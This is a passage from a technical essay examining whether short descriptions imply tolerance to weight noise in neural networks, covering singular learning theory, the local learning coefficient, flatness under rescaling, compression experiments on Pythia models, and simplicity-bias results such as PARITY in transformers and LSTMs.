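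In all of these arguments, tolerance implies a short code. The code and a description of the architecture together specify the function, so a very tolerant network can't compute a function of high Kolmogorov complexity. But a function with a short program can need precise weights. Suppose a network works only if one of its weights equals 1/√2 to a thousand binary digits. The code uses about 1,000 bits for that weight, although a very short program can print the digits. A developer who knows only that honesty has a short description therefore needs a separate argument that a short description implies tolerance.

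### When the curvature is zero

The usual shortcut for measuring tolerance in a network with many weights is to treat the loss near a minimum as a quadratic bowl, with the Hessian giving its curvature in each direction. The weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum then form an ellipsoid. With d weights, its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the product of the curvatures along its axes. If any of these curvatures is zero, the formula gives an infinite volume.

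According to *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, the standard correction is to add a small constant to the zero curvatures. This doesn't help much, because the result depends mostly on the constant chosen. For example, suppose two weights range from −1 to 1 and the loss is w₁², so that w₂ has no effect. With ε = 0.0001, the true low-loss region is a strip with area 0.04. If we add 0.0001w₂² to the loss, the formula gives an area of 0.03. If we add 0.00000001w₂² instead, it gives 3.1, more than three-quarters of the whole square.

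Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted one of its central results to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

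V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The multiplicity m is a whole number that adds a slowly changing logarithmic factor, and c is a constant. The table applies the formula to three losses on the same square, again with ε = 0.0001. The last column gives the number of bits needed to locate the low-loss region within the square.

| Loss | Area of low-loss region | λ | m | Bits |
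|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 | 13.6 |
| w₁² | 0.04 | 1/2 | 1 | 6.6 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 | 4.2 |

The first region is a disc of radius 0.01, and the second is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. The third is a cross along both axes, because the loss stays low if either weight is close to zero. At the centre of the cross every curvature is zero, so the Hessian contains no information about the region's shape.

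Lau and colleagues describe λ informally as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. Halving ε takes one bit for the disc, half a bit for the strip and about 0.41 bits for the cross. The figure for the cross approaches half a bit as ε shrinks and the logarithmic factor matters less.

When the bowl approximation holds, λ is half the number of parameters. Redundant parameters lower it, so researchers often treat it as a measure of how many parameters a network effectively uses. λ is still at least half the number of directions with nonzero curvature, so the Hessian gives a lower limit.

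The last two rows of the table also describe the network that outputs uvx. Near any setting that doubles the input, the loss behaves like w₁². For the function that always outputs zero, the loss at u = v = 0 has the form w₁²w₂². Both functions have λ = 1/2, but at the tolerance used earlier, "output roughly zero" has about fifty times the volume of "double the input". That difference comes entirely from the logarithmic factor and the constant.

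### From volume to code length

Watanabe's theory is about Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings and raises the weight of each setting according to how well it predicts the data. The average probability that all the settings together give to the data is called the evidence, and its negative logarithm is the free energy. With n examples, the free energy is approximately

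nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the best setting. The full formula also subtracts (m − 1) log log n and has a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The second term arises because n examples can't reliably distinguish settings whose losses differ by much less than 1/n. The learner therefore spreads its probability over a region of volume roughly (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. If two solutions fit equally well and have λ = 10 and λ = 11, then after 1,000 examples the first will be about 1,000 times as probable as the second, ignoring constants. If the fits differ, a lower loss can make up for a higher λ.

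Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code exists with the same λ log n term in its length. The sender first transmits an approximate version of the network, then the data, encoded using the network's predictions. Someone who knew the true distribution of the data could skip the first part. The code's extra length compared with that ideal, called the redundancy, is λ log n plus the same smaller terms as in the free energy.

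To see why, suppose the sender transmits a network whose loss is within ε of the best. This adds about nε to the length of the encoded data, and describing the network takes about λ log(1/ε). The total is shortest when ε is λ/n, so the description of the network grows like λ log n. For an ordinary model with 1,000 parameters, λ is 500, and with a million examples the redundancy is about 10,000 bits. If the network's parameters are so redundant that λ is only 50, the figure falls to about 1,000 bits. In the ordinary case each parameter adds half of log n to the message, as in the calculation from Hinton and van Camp's formula.

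The proof assumes that the examples are independent, that some setting of the network matches the true distribution exactly, and that no outcome has a probability too close to zero. Urdshals and colleagues consider the independence assumption a severe limitation for language, although they think it is a reasonable approximation for pretraining, where separate chunks of text can count as examples. They also say their framework doesn't yet explain what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add to a model.

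A more recent theorem connects λ to program length. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, consider the probability that a universal computer fed random bits will print a given set of data. They construct a program that picks the parameters of a model at random and prints data sampled from it. Since no program can pick a real number exactly, it specifies the parameters more precisely as it prints. The rounding changes the log-probability of the t-th item by at most 1/t², so the total error never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. The program's chance of printing any particular data is therefore within a factor of 5.2 of the Bayesian evidence, no matter how long the data are.

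This program is only one of those that the universal computer might run by chance, so the data's code length is at most nL + λ log n, minus the multiplicity term, plus a constant for describing the model. If λ is low, the data therefore have a fairly short code. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the code length, so data with a very short code could still require a network with a high λ, and three decades of refinement to the argument have not changed this.

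### Equal exponents, unequal tolerance

λ describes how volume shrinks as ε falls, not how large it is, so two losses with the same λ can differ in their tolerance of weight error. For example, the losses w² and 1,000w² both have λ = 1/2. At ε = 0.0001, w can move by 0.01 under the first loss but by only about 0.0003 under the second. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raises the first loss by 0.0001 on average and the second by 0.1.

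The difference is in the constant c and is about 5 bits per weight at any tolerance. Constants can be ignored in asymptotic theory because λ log n eventually becomes much larger. With a million examples, however, λ log n is only about 10 bits per weight in this case, so the difference is half as large as that term. Reducing it to 1% of λ log n would require about 10^300 examples.

A loss with a lower λ can even tolerate less weight error. The loss 100,000,000w⁴ has λ = 1/4, half that of w², but at ε = 0.0001 it allows w to move by only 0.001, a tenth of what w² allows. The first loss becomes more tolerant only when ε is below 0.00000001, a change in loss too small to matter to anyone deploying a compressed language model.

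Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. They want this property because two networks that are essentially the same should have the same complexity. But stretching the w axis by a factor of about 32 turns w² into 1,000w², while the size of the noise stays fixed. Since λ doesn't change under stretching, it can't measure tolerance of fixed-size noise. In the two-weight network, λ is 1/2 both at u = 1, v = 2 and at u = 100, v = 0.02, although the steepest curvature is about 2,000 times as high at the second point.

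A developer therefore can't use λ alone to predict how much rounding or random noise a trained network will tolerate. λ can still serve as a measure of complexity for a Bayesian learner with plenty of data.

### Estimating λ by disturbing the weights

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Lau and colleagues use a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is ordinary training with added noise and a restraint:

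1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Take a small batch of examples and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Pull the weights slightly back towards where they started.
4. Add a little random noise to every weight, then return to the second step.
5. After many rounds, average the loss over the settings visited and subtract the loss at the starting point.
6. Multiply the result by nβ, where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampler prefers low losses over high ones.

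If volume grows like ε^λ, the sampled settings have an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), so multiplying that loss by nβ gives λ. The estimate is therefore a rescaled measurement of how much disturbing the weights raises the loss. Lau and colleagues find this natural because, if a trained setting "is simple, its loss should not change too much under reasonable perturbations".

The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear neurons and whose true λ is known. Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 photographs with different SGD settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) lowered the estimated λ and raised accuracy on new images. Most of the networks had almost no training loss, so the estimate revealed a difference between them that the training loss could not.

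For large networks the estimate is further from the exponent λ, partly because of the restraint that keeps the weights near their starting point. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and the strength of the restraint to 300 in their experiments on language models. With perfect sampling, these settings would give an estimate of 0.08 for the loss w² and 0.50 for 1,000w², although λ is 0.5 for both. The estimate for w² is too low because the restraint holds the weights so close to the start that this shallower loss hardly rises. The practical estimate therefore depends on the size of the curvature, which makes it a worse estimate of λ but probably a better guide to noise tolerance.

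The sampling temperature also affects how much detail in the data an LLC estimate reflects. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, break the statistics of text down into patterns of different strengths and prove, under certain assumptions, that LLC estimates are insensitive to the weakest ones. In practice, the sampler measures the landscape for a coarser version of the data, and β controls how coarse it is. This helps explain why estimates can be stable for networks that haven't reached an exact minimum. It also means that an estimate could miss a behaviour that depends on rare or faint patterns.

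### Compressing language models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether the estimates predict compressibility in Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values, choosing the range of those values to do as little damage as possible. Then they looked for the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5.

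Over a wide stretch of training, this critical number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98 across the checkpoints included in the linear fits. Models with a higher LLC needed finer rounding, as the theory predicts. Other limits on the loss gave similar curves.

The fits are limited evidence because they compare checkpoints of the same model and leave some checkpoints out. The critical number and the LLC both rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that the critical number looks much the same plotted against training step as against the LLC. Any other quantity that rises steadily during training might have fitted nearly as well. A stronger test would compare networks that have had equal amounts of training but differ in LLC.

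The theoretical link to rounding is also loose. Urdshals and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits, where d is the number of parameters. The derivation requires a grid cell to have no more volume than the low-loss region, but a cell can meet this condition and still extend outside that region. For the loss w₁² on the square, the low-loss strip has the same area as a square cell of side 0.2. But the strip is only 0.02 wide, so a cell that fits inside it must be ten times narrower, which doubles the requirement from about 3.3 bits per weight to 6.6.

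The rule can't predict actual bit counts for these models either. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues list among the serious problems with current practice. With an estimate of 300 for the largest model and a loss limit of 0.5, the rule gives about 0.00000004 bits per weight, while even a scheme that allows only two values uses one bit per weight. The estimates may still rank the checkpoints of a single model correctly, which is how the experiment uses them.

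The disturbances also raise the loss by far more than the vanishingly small ε in the definition of λ. A rise of 0.5 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word) falls by about 39% on a typical prediction, so a specific behaviour such as honesty could change well before that. The rise can be even larger with the sampler. When nβ is 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks had an average loss about 3.3 higher than the trained one.

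Results for other kinds of damage were more mixed. Urdshals and colleagues also replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less of this, but for the largest model the relation flattened late in training. When they removed attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, the results were too erratic to compare with the LLC.

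They also added random noise directly to the weights, which is the closest test of the view. Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight. When every weight received noise of the same absolute size, the relation was more complicated, probably because the weights change in size during training.

The two-weight network suggests why the type of noise matters. Changing u by 1% changes the slope by 1%, both at u = 1, v = 2 and at u = 100, v = 0.02. Proportional noise therefore affects the two settings equally, while noise of a fixed size does not. λ is also equal at both settings. Measuring rounding by the number of allowed values is more like proportional noise, because the range of those values can expand with the weights. The Pythia results thus support a link between the LLC and tolerance of errors measured relative to the weights, and give much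 weaker support for a link with tolerance of fixed-size errors.

### Programs that tolerate misreading

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) starts from a program, instead of inferring one from a network, and examines the parameters around it. The program is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A second machine simulates the first by looking up its rules, and it may have a small chance of misreading an entry at each lookup. The probabilities of the different misreadings are the parameters. An ordinary program is the point where they are all zero, so it has a neighbourhood, a loss and a λ, much like a trained network.

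Suppose a program's answer depends on one entry, which the simulator misreads with probability p. If the program looks the entry up once, its answer is wrong with probability p. Murfet and Troiani study the square of the error probability, which behaves like the loss close to a correct program. Here the square is p², so λ is 1/2. If the program instead looks the entry up three times and takes a majority vote, its answer is wrong only when at least two lookups go wrong, which happens with probability about 3p². The square is then about 9p⁴, and λ falls to 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first program tolerates a misreading probability of 1%, and the second tolerates nearly 6%.

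Both programs compute the same function. Murfet and Troiani conclude that a Bayesian learner can prefer one algorithm over another even when their outputs are identical, so λ measures the simplicity of the implementation as well as the function. They treat λ as a starting point because they expect that some of the smaller terms in the free energy may be significant for programs.

Their general result on error correction gives an upper bound on λ. It doesn't show that voting halves λ for a whole program, because the simulator can also misread the rules that carry out the vote. The voting version also needs more instructions than the version that reads once, so the more tolerant program can be the longer one.

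## The view that simplicity and robustness are separate properties

Sceptics accept most of the theorems behind the other two views. They doubt that a result about one kind of simplicity applies to another, or that a developer can use either kind to predict how a trained network will react when someone changes its weights.

### One function at any sharpness

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) considered a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. If we multiply every first-layer weight by a positive number α and divide every second-layer weight by α, the network still computes exactly the same function, because this applies the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons to the whole layer at once. But the curvature of the loss is divided by α² along first-layer directions and multiplied by α² along second-layer directions.

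If α = 1,000, a second-layer direction with a curvature of 10 has a curvature of ten million after the rescaling. With squared error, moving 0.001 in that direction raises the loss by 0.000005 before the rescaling and by 5 after it. A larger α would make the network even more fragile without changing its accuracy on new data.

Dinh and colleagues examined the definitions of flatness then in use. Rescaling can raise the steepest curvature, or the sum of all the curvatures, without limit. It can also raise the worst loss within a small distance ε of the minimum. If we shrink the first layer until its weight vector has length ε, the point where those weights are all zero lies within that distance, and there the network gives the same output for every input. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many curvatures large at once, so ignoring a few steep directions doesn't help.

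Volume has the opposite problem, because every minimum has an infinite amount of it. Around any minimum there is a small box in which the loss stays within some tolerance. Rescaling by α moves this box elsewhere without changing the losses inside it. The box stretches in some directions and shrinks in others, but its volume stays the same if the two layers have equally many weights. If α is large enough, the new box doesn't overlap the original. Repeating the step gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume, all inside one connected low-loss region.

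This argument was made against the idea that flat minima explain generalization. The fragility matters to a developer who wants to compress a network, since rounding every weight to the nearest 0.01 could ruin the rescaled network while barely harming the original. But a network's noise tolerance is poor evidence about the function it computes.

One reply is to measure changes relative to the size of the weights. If we multiply each curvature by the square of the corresponding weight, the factors of α² cancel. In the two-weight network that outputs uvx, the curvature along u is 2v², so the product is 2u²v², which equals 8 both at u = 1, v = 2 and at u = 100, v = 0.02. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is one of several attempts to build a measure that rescaling does not change.

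*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) objects that rescaling one neuron at a time can still change the corrected measures. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with one incoming weight of size 1 and a curvature of 1. Multiplying the layer's total squared weight by its total curvature gives 2 × 2 = 4. If we make one incoming weight ten times larger and that neuron's outgoing weight ten times smaller, the product becomes 101 × 1.01, or about 102. Multiplying each squared weight by its own curvature and then adding the results gives 2 in both cases. This version is unaffected by the rescaling, but it measures tolerance of percentage errors rather than of fixed-size noise.

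Functions can also be compared by the flattest network that computes each one, which rescaling can't change. In the two-weight network, the flattest way to multiply by a positive number s has a maximum curvature of 4s. Multiplying by a million is therefore far sharper than multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 with a hundred random digits, even though "multiply by a million" is much shorter to write down. Even the flattest networks don't reliably generalize. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies settings for two-layer ReLU networks where flatness provably implies generalization, and others where some of the flattest networks generalize badly. In some of the latter, algorithms that minimize sharpness still generalized well, so something other than flatness must have helped.

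A fixed distribution over weights solves the problem of these infinite volumes, as it did for the endless band in the two-weight network. If each weight comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation one, the setting (100, 0.02) has a probability density about 10^2,170 times lower than (1, 2), and the endless row of boxes has a finite total probability. Dinh and colleagues think the confusion comes from how later authors used Hinton and van Camp's argument. The code length in that argument compares a cloud of weights with a code agreed beforehand, and it stays the same if we rewrite both in new coordinates. Flatness leaves out the agreed code. Putting a distribution back makes total volume well defined, but it doesn't determine which of a function's many settings training will reach.

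The remaining reply is to use the local learning coefficient λ, which doesn't change under smooth, reversible changes of coordinates. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) presents λ as a new notion of flatness because of this invariance, and proves an inequality linking it to the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature, which rescaling can't change either. But because rescaling changes how steep those directions are without changing λ, λ can't predict tolerance of fixed-size noise.

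The coordinate change must also be smooth. Dinh and colleagues allow changes such as replacing a weight w by its cube root. The loss w² then becomes the sixth power of the new coordinate, and λ drops from 1/2 to 1/6 unless we also transform the distribution over weights.

### Giving up on broad basins

The essay *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives a different reason for losing interest in flatness. It starts by splitting the Hessian of the loss into two parts. The first contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs and the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The second contains the network's second derivatives, multiplied by the slope of the loss. With squared error, this part is zero if the network fits every example exactly.

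The author considers the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs "obviously boring", since they only describe how far the outputs are from their targets, and finds the Jacobian more interesting. Multiplying the Jacobian by its own transpose gives the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for predicting how a training step on one example will change the output on another. Someone who has the full kernel has little reason to reduce it to a single number for the width of the basin. The author also suggests, more speculatively, that the Jacobian closely resembles the network's internal activations. In a network with one linear layer, it is the inputs.

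The Jacobian also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the two-weight network, a small training step at a given learning rate changes the slope about 2,000 times as much at (100, 0.02) as at (1, 2). But this dependence is useful here, because a developer about to fine-tune the network wants to know how much a training step will change the slope.

A commenter replied that singular learning theory (SLT) resolves the matter. According to the commenter, the intuition about broad basins is roughly right, but breadth should be measured by λ, which still distinguishes basins where every curvature is zero. They added that SLT's large-data predictions already hold with about 200 examples.

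*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* is much less confident about that. It warns that in networks with many parameters, the approximation error at any finite amount of data can be very large, even exponential in something like the number of parameters. The commenter's answer also doesn't resolve the essay's main complaint, because λ is still one number for a whole neighbourhood and can't show which outputs will change when the weights do.

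Local measures also can't show how much of parameter space leads down to a given minimum. A forum user writing as kh illustrates this with two craters in a plain. Their floors look the same, but one has a long valley running down into it and therefore drains a much larger area, so gradient descent would end up there far more often.

### Degenerate solutions need not be simple

Even if λ is the right measure of breadth, it might not favour simple functions. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, compares fitting 50,000 data points with a polynomial of degree 500,000 to training a network with 500,000 parameters on 50,000 MNIST images. We expect the polynomial to be useless between the data points, while the network does well on new images. SLT applies to both models if the polynomial's coefficients are built from redundant parameters, so it can't by itself explain the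 difference.

Skalse's counterexample is a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials up to degree four and favours a complicated one over a simpler one that fits equally well. A machine with a single parameter w can do the same. Let it compute

w³ + (1 − w³)x⁴.

Every value of w fits the data point x = 1, y = 1. At w = 1 the machine outputs 1 for every input, and at w = 0 it computes x⁴. If we allow w³ to be off by 0.001, w can range from −0.1 to 0.1 near w = 0, a width of 0.2, while near w = 1 the width is only about 0.0007. If we draw w at random between −2 and 2, we are therefore about 300 times as likely to get something close to x⁴ as something close to the constant function. With enough varied data, λ would be 1/6 if the data came from x⁴ and 1/2 if they came from the constant function.

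The theorems of SLT hold for this machine, so a Bayesian learner with plenty of data will favour low λ here too. Whether settings with low λ compute simple functions depends on the parameter-function map and the prior, and Skalse objects that SLT abstracts away from both. He adds that guarantees for unlimited data aren't very interesting, since classical learning theory already covers that case, and the puzzle is how networks learn from so little. He explains this with the Oxford work on volume, to which he contributed.

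Skalse corrected mistakes that readers found in early versions of the 15-parameter example, and the participants who discussed it in detail accepted that such machines are possible. Several called the example pathological. Skalse agreed, and said that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks.

Daniel Murfet, who works on SLT, replied by separating two questions: how models with too many parameters can generalize at all, and why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He thinks SLT comes close to answering the first and is far from answering the second. It does narrow the second question down. With n examples, the expected loss of a setting drawn from the Bayesian posterior is roughly

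L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is about the lowest loss the model can reach and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much trained models vary. If λ + ν is 500, then 50,000 examples bring the loss within about 0.01 of the best. What remains is to explain why L₀, λ and ν are small for networks trained on natural data, and Murfet said he didn't know much about that. He also accepted that some popular accounts had led readers to think SLT had solved the second question.

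Another participant objected that the polynomial machine has the same symmetries everywhere, while a neural network gains extra ones when it computes something simple. A ReLU network with one input computes a function whose graph is made of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the kink between them disappears, and its position can then shift as far as the next kink without changing the function. This freedom exists only when the graph has fewer kinks than the network could produce. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks but said it depends on how one parameterizes the functions. The link from degeneracy to simplicity therefore depends on particular facts about networks, as Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem depends on idle neurons.

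One commenter raised a similar objection to Skalse's own explanation, pointing out that the upper bound on the volume of complex functions holds for any parameter-function map with a short description, including one for fitting polynomials. The bound therefore can't explain why networks generalize better than polynomials do. The difference would have to lie in the simple functions that could have large volumes under the bound but actually have tiny ones. Networks presumably have fewer such functions, or less important ones, but nobody in the discussion could say why.

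*My impression of singular learning theory* tries to supply the missing step by arguing that a flexible enough architecture can implement a simple function with a few of its bits and leave the rest free to vary. This argument depends mostly on the architecture being flexible enough, since the one-parameter machine above has no spare bits.

The comments on that essay use the two-weight network as an example. Every setting with u = 0 or v = 0 computes the zero function, and SLT predicts that learning will favor the crossing point u = v = 0. The essay's author asked why it matters which setting is more likely when they all compute the same function. It may not matter for generalization, but it does for robustness, because adding 0.01 to both weights gives a slope of 0.0001 at (0, 0) and about 0.01 at (0, 1).

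### Bounding a network by program length

The most direct attempt to join the two kinds of simplicity comes from Lucius Bushnaq at the company Goodfire. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, considers a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform distribution over some finite region of a network's parameter space. It predicts a series of yes-or-no labels, updating after each one. Choose any setting w* in the region as a reference, and any tolerance ε. Let C be the number of bits needed to locate the settings whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε on every possible input. In other words, those settings fill a share 2^(−C) of the region. Then over D examples,

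learner's total error ≤ total error of w* + C + Dε,

with everything measured in bits and averaged over the possible labels.

Each matching setting gives the observed labels at least 2^(−Dε) times the probability that w* gives them. The matching settings make up 2^(−C) of the starting distribution, so the average probability over all settings is at least 2^(−C − Dε) times the probability from w*. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

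Suppose C is 1,000 bits and ε is 0.001. Over 100,000 examples, the learner's total loss exceeds the reference network's by at most 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per example. Over the first 1,000 examples, the bound allows a gap of about one bit per example, which is as large as the gap between random guessing and a perfect reference network.

Unlike the standard SLT results, this bound doesn't require the examples to come from one fixed distribution, and it holds for any amount of data. This is an advance in understanding how a network behaves in unfamiliar situations. But the bound assumes that the learner keeps updating. The learner could predict perfectly during training and then incur all 1,000 bits of loss that the bound allows just after conditions change, so the bound gives no guarantee for a network whose weights are frozen before deployment. It also applies to Bayesian learning rather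 than gradient descent.

More importantly for the sceptics, C is a volume in parameter space, and the theorem does not include the length of a program for the network. Bushnaq connects the two only through a pair of conjectures. The first is that a learner using programs can predict nearly as well as one using a neural network, with some extra error from having to describe the architecture to a computer. He guesses that something like this is true, since a computer can simulate a network. The second is that a network can predict nearly as well as the program-based learner, with some extra error from having to build the computer out of weights. Inferring a large volume from a short description requires this second conjecture, and Bushnaq thinks it is probably false for architectures in general. His definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials.

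An earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, went further and described Bayesian learning on recurrent networks as equivalent to learning over programs of limited length, running time and memory. Bushnaq had hoped to prove the second conjecture for transformers that write out intermediate steps, because they can simulate a computer with limited time and memory. But a transformer's unused weights aren't as free as the ignored bits after a program's end marker. A neuron that stores no part of the program still has to stay inactive, for instance through a strongly negative bias, and this restricts its weights. He could only get a version that multiplies the program's length by some factor greater than one. If the factor were 1.5, a program of 100 bits would count as 150 bits.

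### Short in which language

Skalse says it is a mistake to describe a function as having a low λ, because its λ can be high in one architecture and low in another. The participant who raised the point about kinks replied that Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, or reference machine, and that a network's architecture plays the same role. On this view, only differences in complexity matter.

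But the constant number of bits needed to translate between languages can reverse those differences when the behaviours are short. Suppose that in one language "assert only what you believe" takes 100 bits and "assert what the listener wants to hear" takes 120. If interpreters between this language and a second one take 1,000 bits each, the theory allows the second language to need 600 bits for honesty and 80 for flattery. A table of a million memorized answers, however, might take millions of bits in either language, so it would be more complex than honesty in both. The general theory can therefore support a preference for rules over memorized tables, but it gives little basis for predicting which of two short rules a network will prefer.

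Bushnaq would reply that the constant is small for the machines people normally consider, provided the second machine has enough extra time and memory. That is reasonable for two programming languages, but a neural architecture is a much less conventional machine. A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and can't run a loop for arbitrarily many steps, and transformers have trouble with PARITY, which takes one line of code. If the architecture can't simulate an ordinary computer, there may be no such constant, and the factor in Bushnaq's attempted proof would make the gap grow with the program's length.

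Even within a single language, the length of the shortest program may be the wrong measure of simplicity. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a function can also be simple because it has many codes. If one function has a single code of 20 bits and another has 1,024 codes of 25 bits, random bits are 32 times as likely to produce the second, although its shortest code is longer. Counting all of a function's codes brings description length closer to volume, but a developer can't count them by looking at a brief description in English.

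Skalse expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates), or something close to that, rather than functions with short programs. For a language model that has already learned what people mean by belief and assertion, the relevant length may be the number of extra bits needed to turn those concepts into honest behaviour. That number could be very small, but it would be measured using the trained model as the reference machine, and we can't infer from a short sentence about honesty how many of the model's weights would have to be set precisely.

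## Whether a short description guarantees a large volume

The simplicity-bias bound only sets an upper limit on a pattern's probability. As *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes, it implies that probable patterns must be simple. A developer who hopes that honesty fills a large region of parameter space because it is easy to describe is relying on the converse, that simple patterns are probable, which the bound doesn't imply.

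For a universal computer fed with random bits, a short description does guarantee that a string has at least a certain probability. If a string has a 20-bit program, the first 20 random bits will match that program about once in a million tries, so the computer produces the string at least that often. But this works only because the computer can run any program. A map with less computing power may be unable to run the short program, or may need a much longer input to produce the same string.

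### Simple outputs that hardly ever occur

Dingle and colleagues (2019) studied three maps small enough to try every input. The first maps a sequence of 15 letters of RNA, a chain molecule that folds back on itself, to its folded structure. About a billion sequences give only 346 structures. The second is a finite state transducer, a machine with five internal states that reads 30 bits one at a time and writes one bit for each. The third is a perceptron with seven inputs. Its seven weights and one bias can each take eight values, which gives about 17 million parameter settings. In all three maps, the common outputs were simple, but many other simple outputs were rare.

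Two of the RNA structures are symmetric and have the same estimated complexity, yet one is about 560 times as common as the other. The rarer one has several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form. The transducer rarely produces a run of zeros followed by an equally long run of ones, although that output is simple. Its five states aren't enough to count to 15, so the input has to determine when the switch happens.

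Dingle and colleagues attribute the shortfall to unusually simple inputs. Suppose a map takes 30-bit inputs, and one of its outputs has a 10-bit description. Ignoring constants, the ceiling for this output is about a million inputs. If it has only 32, we can specify any of them in 15 bits, using 10 for the output and 5 for the input's position in the list of 32. Most 30-bit strings take about 30 bits to specify, so an output 15 bits below its ceiling can come only from inputs about 15 bits simpler than usual. In the RNA example, the most complex sequence that folds into the common structure has an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits, compared with 8.6 for the rare structure. In a neural network, therefore, only unusually regular weights can compute a simple function that is far below its ceiling.

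Some simple functions have no volume. A perceptron can't compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The bias b would have to be zero or negative, so that the output is 0 when both inputs are off, while b + w₁ and b + w₂ would both have to be positive. But then b + w₁ + w₂ would be positive too, so the perceptron would also output 1 when both inputs are on.

Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, studied four maps: the transducer, longer RNA sequences, polynomial curves with random coefficients, and economic time series from the World Bank. For the transducer, some outputs at every level of complexity, including the simplest, had probabilities as low as about one in 100 million. Each time series was a 16-bit string recording whether each value was above the series' average. Eight zeros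 followed by eight ones was about 1,000 times as common as a string of ones with a single zero in the middle, despite having the same estimated complexity. Any steady growth produces the first string, while the second requires one very low value among high ones.

They also tested how well complexity alone predicts which of two outputs is more probable. When they generated the pairs from random inputs, choosing the simpler output was right 78% to 82% of the time. When they instead gave every output on the list an equal chance of being drawn, accuracy fell to between 63% and 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 63% was for the transducer, the only map they had sampled thoroughly, and they think the other figures are too high. A developer who starts from a description of honesty is closer to the second case, because they are picking a behaviour from a list, not drawing random weights.

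Poor compression can't explain these results, because a compressor that misses a pattern makes an output look too complex, which would put it above the ceiling rather than far below it. Alaskandarani and Dingle found rare simple outputs in essentially every map they knew of with a simplicity bias, and they recommend assuming that such outputs exist unless the system actually runs arbitrary programs.

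### PARITY in two architectures

PARITY, the test for an even number of ones, is the best-studied example in neural networks. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* reports how often networks with random parameters compute it on strings of five bits. There are 2^32 functions on such strings, so if all were equally common, PARITY would turn up about once in four billion draws. Among ten million random LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read their input one item at a time and keep a memory, about one in 30,000 computed PARITY, roughly 140,000 times that rate. None of ten million random transformers did. If the true share were above about one in three million, at least one would probably have appeared, so PARITY is probably at least 100 times rarer in these transformers than in the LSTMs.

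Transformers did better than LSTMs on functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. They learned these functions almost perfectly even when 10% of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs memorized the wrong labels and did poorly on new strings.

Description length depends on the language, but Hahn and Rofin show that PARITY has a short program even in RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate a transformer's. The program marks each 1 in the string at which the running count of 1s, from left to right, exceeds half their total. The total is odd exactly when more than half of the 1s are marked. For example, if there are three 1s, the program marks the second and third, which are a majority, but if there are four, it marks the third and fourth, which are only half.

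PARITY amounts to one majority vote inside another, and transformers learn majority votes easily. A restricted version of RASP may have no program for PARITY, and Hahn and Rofin don't rule out that description length in a language like that plays a part. But knowing that a language captures what transformers can express isn't enough to predict which functions take up large volumes of their parameter space.

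### Magnifying one bit in a thousand

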